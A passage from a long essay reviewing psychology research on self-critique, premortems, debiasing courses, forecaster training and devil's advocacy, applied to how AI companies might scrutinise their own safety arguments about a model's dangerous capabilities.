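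More seriously, a player gets credit for a falsification only if the judgement is correct. The masters agreed with the program on more lines of all kinds, 6.6 each against 2.4 for the weaker players. Refutations made up 48% of the masters' correctly judged lines and 50% of the weaker players'. So the masters may have been better at judging every kind of line, rather than looking harder for refutations. The weaker players also believed in more plans that the program rated as bad, 2.6 against 1.6, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

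Even on this reading, the masters saw more often that their own ideas would fail, which is what one wants from an author. They may have done so because they knew more chess. Byrne leaned towards this explanation, linking the ability to falsify to the large store of knowledge that experts accumulate, according to BioEd Online. If knowledge is the reason, a company that wants better self-critique might gain more by having people who know power grids write the argument than by urging its existing authors to be humble. Cowley and Byrne still planned to analyse the random positions, where the masters' knowledge would help less. If the masters found more refutations there too, that would point to a habit of looking for flaws rather than to knowledge.

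But knowledge can't be sufficient, because Cowley and Byrne also cite a study that found a tendency to seek confirmation among experienced scientists on the Apollo missions. Unlike much research, chess provides an opponent who is determined to find the flaw in a plan, and it reveals the flaw within minutes. A player who overlooks the opponent's reply loses the game, and after thousands of games, thinking about the reply is part of choosing a move. A scientist can publish a mistake and hear nothing for years. Whoever made the power-grid claim does have opponents in the form of attackers, but they don't comment on drafts, and those who break into something with the model's help may not tell anyone. Chess therefore seems to support both the habit view and the division-of-labour view, because people can learn to anticipate criticism, and they do so where somebody else has criticised them relentlessly.

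Some psychologists doubt that anyone can really try to refute their own best guess. Cowley and Byrne describe an experiment in which Fenna Poletiek told people doing the number puzzle to try. They proposed sets of numbers that didn't fit their guess, but they expected the answer "no", which would have supported it. This makes some sense, because anyone who expected the guess to fail would have made a different one. The chess players had an easier job, since they were comparing several moves and hadn't committed to any. People writing a safety argument may likewise find it easier to criticise their ideas while they are still considering several.

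But they needn't attack every idea as soon as it appears. In another experiment that Cowley and Byrne cite, people had to work out the laws of an artificial universe on a computer screen. Those who succeeded tended to collect support for a hypothesis first and to try to refute it once they had one worth attacking. A team that works this way has a problem if its release date arrives before it has tried to refute its ideas.

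### Scientists at work

Baker (1994) pointed out in *How Scientists Reason* that some psychology experiments have found that people ignore findings that conflict with their hypotheses, and others that people concentrate on them. One way to find out what scientists do is to observe them at work in their laboratories.

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. His *How scientists think* describes how he followed 19 research projects, recorded the weekly laboratory meetings, and interviewed the scientists before and after they presented their work. According to Times Higher Education, more than half the experiments discussed in his recordings produced unexpected results. The scientists often learned that they had been wrong without trying to refute themselves, feedback that a positive test in the number puzzle never gave.

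At the meetings, other members of the laboratory helped interpret the results by asking questions and proposing different experiments and explanations. Dunbar says that they often forced the presenter to rethink. The senior scientist who ran the laboratory was usually a partner in the project under discussion and so had a stake in it. The other members presumably had less to lose by objecting.

Dunbar chose successful laboratories and studied where new ideas come from. He didn't count how many flaws the presenters had already found on their own, so we can't tell from his observations how much the meetings added. He did notice that scientists often couldn't remember the steps by which an idea had developed, so he relied more on the recordings than on interviews. The same caution applies when a company asks its staff afterwards how hard they looked for flaws in a safety argument, because they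 might answer honestly and still be wrong.

Scientists also sometimes find flaws in their own work after publishing it. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, invited psychologists to describe any of their own published findings that they had lost confidence in. The Loss-of-Confidence Project accepted a statement only if the doubt concerned the main result and came mostly from problems with the theory or methods, and the author took responsibility for the error. Authors who had lost confidence only because others couldn't replicate the result did not qualify.

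The project's website had about 4,700 page views, and the first call, which ran from December 2017 to July 2018, produced statements about six studies. A second call brought the total to 13. In the researchers' anonymous survey of scientists in various fields, almost half of those who replied said they had lost confidence in a finding they had published, according to Rohrer's account in Social Science Space. The sample was not representative, and people with doubts may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be much lower. Still, there is a wide gap between what scientists will admit anonymously and what they will sign. A company could therefore let the people who wrote a safety argument say anonymously which claim they trust least.

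The statements give a better idea of how experts miss their own mistakes. In 1992, Christopher Chabris and a co-author reported that the right half of the brain matters more for chess skill. Chabris now says that they analysed the data in many ways, reported the most favourable result, and chose an unusual rule for discarding outlying data because it suited their hypothesis. Yet they recognised the problem with running many analyses when a reviewer asked for about ten more. They refused, and explained to the editor that so many tests would make the statistics invalid. At least 25 years passed before Chabris published his doubts about the finding.

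In a paper on why extraverts enjoy social situations, Richard Lucas and his co-author left out some participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. Lucas still finds it plausible that they had, but he admits that he and his co-author would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they wanted. Rickard Carlsson's published paper did not mention a third test that would have complicated its story. A reader could hardly have discovered this from the paper, which supports Feynman's point that authors know things about their work that nobody else can check.

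In at least one case, an outsider prompted researchers to correct their own work. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had published their data and analysis code with a paper on women's preferences for make-up. A colleague who wanted to use the material for a workshop noticed a problem with the main analysis. Jones and DeBruine looked into it for a couple of days, agreed that the key result no longer held, and asked the journal to retract the paper. They deserve credit for acting so fast, but they might never have found the problem if they hadn't shared their data.

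All 13 statements come from people who volunteered to admit a mistake in public. They are examples of how self-correction happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. They also exclude people who quietly found and fixed a flaw before publication.

### From psychology to AI teams

None of the people in these studies was building AI systems, so applying the results to AI companies takes some inference. Lucas's admission carries over most directly. When the team that made the power-grid claim tests its model, it hopes for a low score. If the score is surprisingly high, the team will probably check whether the model found the hidden string through a shortcut that wouldn't exist in a real control room. If the score is low, the team has less reason to check whether one of the model's tools crashed halfway through. Each check may be reasonable, but if the team makes only the first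 kind, its errors will tend to make the model look safer than it is.

The same thing can happen in ordinary AI research. Someone who compares a new training method with an older one, the baseline, has to decide how much effort to spend tuning the baseline. If the new method loses, the researcher looks for a bug in it, but if it wins, the comparison seems finished, even if a few more days of work on the baseline would have reversed the result. The researcher can do this without intending to mislead anyone.

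A paper's limitations section doesn't reveal much about whether its authors looked for flaws in their own proposal. It lists the flaws they found and chose to disclose, so a reader can't distinguish authors who found three flaws from authors who found ten and listed three. The number of flaws an outside reviewer finds later is not a good measure either, because it depends on the reviewer's skill as well as the authors' effort.

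Recording which test results the team rechecked, and why, would be more informative. If the team rechecked nine of its ten alarming results and one of its ten reassuring ones, a reviewer would know to start with the nine reassuring results it hadn't rechecked. The team could also decide on its checks before seeing any scores and apply them to every result, so that it looks for bugs as thoroughly after a low score as after a high one.

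## Whether self-critique can be trained

A company that wants its staff to criticise their own work might hope for any of three results. A well-timed question might help the author of a safety argument see a flaw on the spot. A course might lead the author to look for flaws months later without being asked. Or the author might look for flaws even when finding one would delay a release they have spent a year working towards. People often treat evidence for one of these results as evidence for all three. Psychologists have fairly good evidence that questions help on the spot, some evidence that courses have lasting effects, and much less evidence about people with a stake in the plan they are judging.

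### Asking why you might be wrong

The simplest prompt asks people to consider the opposite of what they believe. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They tried the prompt on people judging new evidence about social issues and on people testing an impression of someone's personality. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, reviewed research on reducing bias and described considering the opposite as a strategy that has reduced several kinds of bias.

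Whoever wrote the power-grid claim could apply the prompt by asking, "If the model had scored above the threshold, would I still think these exercises were a fair test?" If that score would have led them to look for faults in the exercises, they should look for them now.

The prompt can help experts too. An anchor is a number that pulls people's later estimates towards it, even if it's a poor guide. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts an anchor in a real-world setting, and it influenced them less if they listed arguments against it. If a draft safety argument puts the chance of serious harm at 1%, that number is an anchor for its readers. A reviewer could ask each reader for reasons why 1% is wrong before asking for their own estimate.

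But somebody has to remember to ask, and according to Korteling and colleagues, most studies of bias reduction measure the effect right after the training, on the same kind of task. A prompt that works under those conditions is still useful, since a company can print it on a form, but its success doesn't show that anyone has acquired a habit.

### Running a premortem

In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, and the silence turned out to be part of the lesson. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

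A premortem replaces "Any comments?" with a question that assumes there is something wrong:

1. Everyone reads the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed, and describes the failure as something that has already happened.
3. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, without talking to the others.
4. People read out their reasons and someone records them. Nobody may object or start a discussion yet, according to The Uncertainty Project, a website about decision-making.
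5. The group clarifies the reasons and puts similar ones together. It may also estimate how likely each one is.
6. The group decides which risks need a plan and which assumptions need a test.

Suppose a company plans to release the model from the power-grid claim in October. The leader tells the team that it is now the following April, and that an amateur has used the model to cut off electricity to a small city. After five minutes of writing, the list might include these reasons:

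| What went wrong | What the team had assumed | What the team does now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker let the model run code | A low score without running code means a low score with it | Repeats the exercises with code allowed |
| The model could do the hard exercises that the team had dropped | The remaining exercises were representative | Runs the dropped exercises |
| Somebody published better hacking tools in December | One round of tests would cover the model for as long as people used it | Sets a date for new tests, and repeats them sooner if better tools appear |
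| The company's monitoring flagged the attacker on a Saturday, and nobody looked until Monday | Someone would always read the warnings | Arranges weekend cover |

In an ordinary meeting, whoever remembered the dropped exercises would have to object to a plan that everyone else seems happy with. In a premortem, finding flaws is the task, so the person who mentions one looks competent rather than disloyal. McDermott remembers that in an earlier session with Klein, she felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. The pressure gave her a reason to speak, though similar pressure keeps people quiet in many meetings.

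Before running the new tests, a safety team should also write down which results would delay the release. Otherwise it may explain away a high score on the dropped exercises, as it might have done before the premortem.

The premortem also has a weakness. It starts by assuming the plan has failed, so the team can't use it to estimate how likely failure is. An imaginative group could come up with twenty ways for a good plan to go wrong.

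### What the tests of premortems measured

Klein tested his premortem technique in 2010 with Veinott and Wiggins. According to Collins in *The premortem*, 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons. The students then came up with solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

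A fall in confidence is useful if people were too confident, but it doesn't show that they found a real flaw. The later rise is harder to interpret, because the students might have improved the plan or might just have felt better after writing down an answer to each worry. A company's team could similarly imagine the attack on the power grid, become alarmed, add weekend cover for the monitoring system, and feel ready to release the model. That confidence is justified only if the monitoring would catch the attacker, which the team has to test separately.

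People who recommend premortems often cite a figure of 30%. In the version Collins quotes, people who imagine a future event as already over get 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for it. The claim comes from *Back to the future*, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on how people explain events they imagine as past or future. It was published 18 years before Klein's article on premortems in the *Harvard Business Review*. The figure describes a change in people's explanations after they imagine an event as having happened, which is only one part of a premortem. It doesn't mean that teams using premortems find 30% more of the flaws in their plans, or that 30% fewer of their projects fail.

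The word "correctly" is also questionable. To mark an explanation as correct, an experimenter has to know why the event happened, and nobody knows that for a project that hasn't finished. Counting the reasons people write down is easy, but a company needs to know which of them would have made the plan fail, and that is much harder to tell.

### Courses that teach people to avoid bias

Telling people that biases exist hasn't been enough to reduce them, according to Korteling and colleagues, so researchers have tried courses that include practice. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared two kinds of training in *Debiasing Decisions*, a study funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. One was a half-hour video that defined three biases, including confirmation bias, and suggested ways to avoid them. The other was a computer game that took about an hour. Players looked for a missing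 neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence, such as how to test a hunch. After each of three levels, they learned how biased their decisions were, then did practice problems with immediate feedback.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video, and 243 finished the session. They measured everyone's confirmation bias before the course, immediately after it, and again eight weeks later, when 196 took part. The table gives the reduction in bias since the first test as an effect size, d, which is roughly the change in the average score in standard deviations.

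| Course | Straight afterwards | Eight weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The game lost about half its effect in two months, but the remaining effect was still larger than the video's immediate effect. The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it hadn't covered. Since there was no untrained group, all four figures may include some improvement from having taken a similar test before. This can't easily explain the game's advantage over the video, because both groups took the same tests.

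Straight after the session, the people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases and telling them apart, while the players scored 59. Both groups had started at about 35. The video group was therefore better at identifying biases despite being worse at avoiding them, much as a sceptic would expect. A company that judged its training by a quiz about biases would choose the wrong course.

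### A disguised test in a business school

People in a laboratory know that someone is examining their thinking, and Daniel Kahneman and others have suspected that trained people correct their biases only when something reminds them to. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this by offering the same game to graduate business students at HEC Paris. Some students played it before they were given a case study in one of their ordinary classes, and others played it afterward. Neither the university nor the teachers mentioned any connection between the game and the case study.

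The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. Racing looks attractive if the engine is unlikely to fail. A graph of past failures at different temperatures seems inconclusive. Students can see the danger only by comparing it with a second graph, which shows the races without failures on a different scale. Together, the graphs show that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold, so the team should withdraw.

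Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained ones, a difference of 13.4 percentage points and a relative reduction of 19%. At that rate, the school had to train seven or eight students to change one decision. The printed abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives the relative reduction as 29%, but the abstract on the journal's website now gives 19%, which agrees with the paper's own percentages. The paper's 95% confidence interval is wide, allowing for a benefit of about 2 to 26 percentage points if 72.2% is the right figure for untrained students.

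The students picked their own training sessions, so the more careful ones might have signed up for earlier dates. The trained students did score slightly higher on a short test of whether people question their first answer. Sellier and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The difference remained after they controlled for that test and for students' grades. It was also larger, at 48% against 73%, among the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case and so had chosen similar dates. These checks make that explanation less likely, though the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

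The effect may also last. Among 57 students who had trained at least six weeks before the case, 63% raced, compared with 57% of those who had trained within the previous 11 days. With groups of this size, a six-point gap could easily be chance, so the study is weak evidence of how fast the training wears off.

The students also wrote down their reasons, which helps clarify what the training changed. Trained students gave fewer reasons for racing than untrained students, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more reasons against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but that difference was not statistically significant. The training seems to have made students less eager to argue for racing, but not much better at finding reasons against it. The students may have thought of some of these reasons only after deciding. If training had the same effect on a safety team, its members might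 write a more modest argument that still contained the flaw.

### How typical these results are

Most courses do less well than the game. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with almost 11,000 students. On average, training improved scores by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. This may overstate the benefit, because every trial had either a high risk of bias or too little information to rule one out.

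*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers' account of their review, describes confirmation bias as "almost impossible to budge through education". This is hard to reconcile with the large effects in the game experiment. The results may differ because the review compared trained students with controls, whereas the 1.09 figure compares players with their own earlier scores. The game may also teach better than most courses. The reviewers found that games did better than lectures, and that students seemed to need to make a decision and learn immediately where it had gone wrong.

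Korteling and colleagues looked for lasting effects and found only 12 studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training. Only one of those, apparently the one with the racing case, also tested whether the effect carried over to realistic decisions in a different setting. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. Practising again may help the effect last. In one experiment they describe, people who played a game twice showed less confirmation bias after eight weeks than people who played it once, although the two groups had done equally well straight after training.

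### Training forecasters

Tetlock and Mellers's team in the forecasting tournaments, the Good Judgment Project, asked volunteers questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, and scored them when the answer was known. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

B = 2(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so false confidence is expensive.

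Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to one of two 45-minute courses or to none. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures. Probability training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. The researchers also assigned some people to work alone and others to work in teams whose members could criticise each other's reasoning. In the first year, these were the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life:

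| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Over the whole year, probability training helped more than scenario training, and scenario training helped more than no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four annual tournaments.

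The results give some support to two of the rival views. People can learn to judge better in less than an hour, as someone who believes in habit would hope. But in the table, an untrained forecaster gained more from joining a team than from taking either course, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. The comparison is slightly biased towards teams, because team members were also taught to criticise one another constructively. A company doesn't have to choose between training and teams, since trained people in teams had the best scores.

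Chang and colleagues designed scenario training to closely resemble the training that intelligence analysts already received. It taught forecasters to question their views, explore their assumptions and think about the best and worst cases. This is close to what many people mean by self-critique, but it helped less than learning to ask how often similar things had happened. Chang and colleagues caution that they don't know which parts of the training helped. Even so, the people who wrote the power-grid argument might learn more from checking past claims than from discussing their assumptions again. If the company has said twenty times that a model couldn't do some task, and outsiders proved it wrong within a year in five of those cases, the team should start from a 25% chance that it is wrong again.

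The company could also give its authors the feedback that forecasters get. An author might put an 80% probability on the claim that no outside tester will get the model past the threshold within six months. If the claim turns out to be true, the author scores 0.08, and if it turns out to be false, 1.28 (lower is better). After a few dozen predictions like this, the company would know how far to trust the author's 80%. This wouldn't work for the rare disasters that matter most, because there are too few of them to test the author's predictions.

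### From other people's problems to one's own

People who judge one subject well don't necessarily judge another well. Morewedge and colleagues mention weather forecasters, who give accurate probabilities of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge. They also cite a study in which philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as academics without that training.

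This is a reason for caution about teaching the security mindset, since Schneier's students mostly practised on other people's systems. A course could have students design something, defend it in writing, and list its weaknesses a month later. A classmate would then make a separate list of the design's weaknesses. If the classmate keeps finding serious flaws that the designer missed but knew enough to spot, the designer is still judging the design too leniently.

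AI developers also face a pressure that the people in these experiments didn't. The business students lost nothing if they withdrew from an imaginary race, and the forecasters had little reason to care which way a question about Berlusconi came out. Someone who finds a serious flaw in the power-grid argument may delay a product that colleagues have spent a year on. The training might still work under that pressure, but we can't learn whether it does from experiments in which nobody has anything to lose by changing their mind.

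A company could test whether self-critique can be trained by training half of the staff who write its safety arguments, then recording whether each person, trained or not, makes one decision correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the racing case, it would need nearly 200 people in each group, and few companies are likely to have 400 people who write safety arguments.

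Two earlier designs suggest how a smaller trial might work. In *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and the normal military method for the rest. Each team was its own comparison, which requires far fewer people than comparing separate groups. Gandhi (2021) compared premortems with doing nothing and with other prompts, including one that asked for reasons things would go well. Comparing premortems with other prompts helps separate the effect of imagining failure from that of simply thinking about the plan again.

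An AI company could combine the two. Each team would run a premortem on some sections of its safety argument and spend the same amount of time rereading the others, with a coin toss deciding which. A reviewer who didn't know about the coin toss would then list the serious flaws remaining in every section. Because the company would count flaws rather than people, a few dozen authors might be enough. They would also be working on arguments whose failure would have consequences for them.

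## Assigned critics and sincere dissenters in groups

Even if everyone working on a safety argument learns to look for flaws, the team still has to combine what its members find. A team can approve an argument even when its members together know enough to reject it.

### How a group can miss what its members know

Suppose an engineer, a tester and a security analyst have to decide whether the power-grid claim is ready. All three know the same four reasons to accept it, and each also knows two reasons for doubt that the others haven't heard. If every reason counts equally, all three arrive in favour, even though together they have six reasons against the claim and only four for it.

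Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues) defines it as a case in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what each member alone knows. Groups often don't do this and, according to Klocke (2007), just add up the preferences members had beforehand, which here would give a vote of three to nothing. Even if she isn't timid, the engineer may leave out her two doubts because they didn't change her own mind.

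At other times people do see the problem and keep quiet. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length, in groups where everyone else was secretly working for him. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about a third of the time. When one of the others gave a different answer that was even further off, the rate fell to 9%. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger, even a wrong one, frees the others to disagree.

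Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, the best-known account of why groups stay silent, holds that close-knit groups under stress suppress doubts to preserve agreement. The theory rests largely on case studies of political disasters, and the evidence for it is mixed. The review *Alive and Well after 25 Years* describes a 1979 study in which Tetlock compared American leaders' public statements in supposed groupthink cases, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, with those in cases of better decision-making. In the groupthink cases, the leaders spoke more simplistically about policy and more favourably about their own side. The theory also predicted that they would be more negative about their opponents, but they weren't.

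### Making some people argue the other side

Management researchers have mostly compared three ways of running a meeting. In a consensus group, people discuss the problem until they agree. With devil's advocacy, half the group drafts a plan, the other half attacks it, and the first half revises it until everyone can accept it. With dialectical inquiry, the second half must also write a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. For the power-grid claim, a devil's advocate would explain why the exercises might be too easy. Someone using dialectical inquiry would assume that the model can help an amateur and write a safety plan based on that assumption.

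David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had small groups of business students analyze a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Judges rated the assumptions and recommendations of the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups higher than those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again.

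In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers whose careers were advancing fast. Again, both conflict methods led to better decisions than consensus, and the managers who used them reported rethinking their assumptions more but accepted the group's decision less. This time the two conflict methods did equally well. With practice, all the groups made better decisions in less time and their members liked the process more, so a company that drops devil's advocacy after one unpleasant trial may be giving up too early.

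One explanation is that arguing helps a group use its most capable members. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with what its members had produced alone. Groups that used either conflict method made better recommendations than their best member had made alone. Consensus groups didn't reliably do better than their average member.

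Most other comparisons also favour conflict over plain agreement. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis (1990) found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. The evidence is much less clear on which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result.

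A bigger worry is how researchers judge whether one plan is better than another. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) objected to relying on judges' opinions and used a computerised business game instead. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research than the others. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of better long-term planning, but higher spending doesn't show that a group decided well. The managers in the study also formed only eight groups, two for each method and two as controls. Still, people in the conflict groups were more satisfied than those in the consensus groups, so the unpleasantness that Schweiger's team found isn't inevitable.

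A forecast, unlike a business plan, can be checked against what happens. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins quotes an account of an experiment in which groups of five undergraduates predicted a campus shop's sales. Each student first made a private estimate. Each group then used one of four methods to reach a joint estimate, and the researcher compared the joint estimate's error with the error of a simple average of the private estimates.

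| How the group reached its estimate | Reduction in error compared with averaging |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing one member to decide | 7.5% |
| Anonymous estimates over several rounds (the Delphi method) | 2.3% |
| Listing reasons why the average might be too high or too low | 1.3% |
| Discussing it until everyone agreed | 0.8% |

The third method is the closest to devil's advocacy, and it barely beat ordinary discussion. The best individual members would have reduced the error by 11.6%. The groups were fairly good at picking these people, but the people they picked then made their estimates worse by moving them towards the group's average. The exact figures don't mean much with so few students and only one kind of task, but they suggest that a group can identify its expert and still persuade that person to give a less accurate answer.

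### When the critic means it

All these experiments compare an assigned critic with no critic or with another assigned critic. Nemeth ran two experiments to find out how an assigned critic compares with someone who really disagrees. She describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone privately favoured less than $150,000. The researchers controlled the messages, so each participant saw two others agree with her. Depending on the condition, the third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate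 used identical words.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent listed more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position.

Nemeth concludes that devil's advocates can leave people more convinced that they were right. But she describes comparing them with people who faced a sincere dissenter, who may have moderated their views. Showing that a devil's advocate makes people more convinced would require comparing them with people who faced no dissent.

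The second experiment tested whether it matters what people think the devil's advocate believes. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the researchers typing the same script each time. She was a sincere dissenter in some groups and a devil's advocate in others, where her own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to match it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that groups with the sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one known to believe what she argued.

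That last result is odd, because the only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to do it. Nemeth suggests that people see no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part, and that an assigned critic doesn't show the courage of someone who speaks up unasked. This is discouraging for companies that rotate the role of critic through a team. It may also affect second-line teams, whose job is to object, although colleagues presumably learn over time which of their objections are sincere.

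These findings conflict less with Schweiger's than they seem to. His assigned critics had to build a case against a plan, and the planners had to answer it or change the plan. Nemeth's critic read from a script, and nobody had to revise anything in response. An assigned critic can therefore be useful if the group has to deal with the objections, and nearly useless if people only have to hear them. Sincere dissent seems to make people think even when they don't have to respond to it.

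Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, while in others a minority favoured a different one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how much each group sought information that supported the option it already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made groups less confident in their choice and so gave them more reason to look for evidence against it.

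A dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In the later experiment on hidden profiles, 135 groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites did better, even when all of those favourites were wrong, because they discussed more of what each person knew. They did better still if one member had been right from the start.

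A company can look for people who already disagree, since it can't order anyone to disagree sincerely. Before the meeting, everyone who has read the power-grid argument could anonymously write down how likely they think it is to be wrong. If most people say 5% and somebody says 40%, the team knows it has a real dissenter and can ask for that person's reasons, in writing if necessary. This is close to the Delphi method, which Collins reports did better than averaging people's separate estimates in 12 of 14 studies.

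The company can also invite a critic who is known to disagree. In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. It abolished the office in its traditional form in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and believed it. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects he made it examine the evidence more carefully.

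### From student groups to expert teams

Much of this evidence comes from strangers who worked together for an hour or two on a one-off problem. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies published over fifty years. The experiments, which mostly used students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, which followed practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry. The managers had a leader and the experimental groups didn't, as Fjermestad points out, and employees also know what their boss hopes to hear.

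Intelligence analysts are a closer match than students for people who write safety arguments, because they too make long, technical judgements from incomplete evidence and often don't learn whether they were right. American intelligence agencies widely adopted devil's advocacy and similar techniques after they misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes, but Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies had hardly evaluated them. One of the few tests was a 2004 experiment on a technique in which analysts compare several hypotheses and look for evidence against each. Artner and colleagues report that the technique reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. If devil's advocacy works the same way, it would help an expert team less than the student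 experiments suggest.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) drew a sample from more than 2,000 studies and judged the evidence for devil's advocacy moderate to strong. He also surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and a third said they never used such techniques. Time pressure didn't seem to explain this, but analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had been trained in them and thought them valuable.

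The ranking probably carries over best, because real disagreement did better than assigned criticism among employees and managers, and assigned criticism did better than no criticism among middle managers. How large the benefit would be in a team that has worked together for a year is unknown.

### What makes people speak up

Sincere dissenters help a group only if they speak up. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Amy Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for taking interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. She measured it by asking team members, for example, whether mistakes on their team were often held against them. Teams that felt safer did more to learn from their work, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that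 did more of this performed better.

Edmondson had come to the subject through an earlier study of hospital wards, where she expected better teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. The better-led wards recorded more mistakes, and she concluded that their nurses were more willing to report them, not that they made more. A company that counts the doubts its teams raise about their safety arguments could easily mistake more doubts for weaker arguments, and reward the teams that keep quiet.

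Later work mostly supports her. Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples in a meta-analysis and found that people in psychologically safe groups shared more information, learned more and did better work. Sanner and Bunderson (2015) found the link stronger where the work demands more knowledge and creativity, as AI research does. But nearly all of this evidence is correlations from surveys. Safety may help a team succeed, but success may also make a team feel safe, and we know little about what happens when a company tries to raise psychological safety.

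Team members can get on well without feeling safe to disagree. If they avoid disagreement because they like one another, the team is pleasant but has the same problem of conformity as Asch's groups. Too much conflict is also harmful, since De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. People also judge how safe it is to object by what happened to the last person who did, so dismissals like those at OpenAI will affect colleagues' judgment whatever the official reason.

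### Team B: critics who disagreed and were wrong

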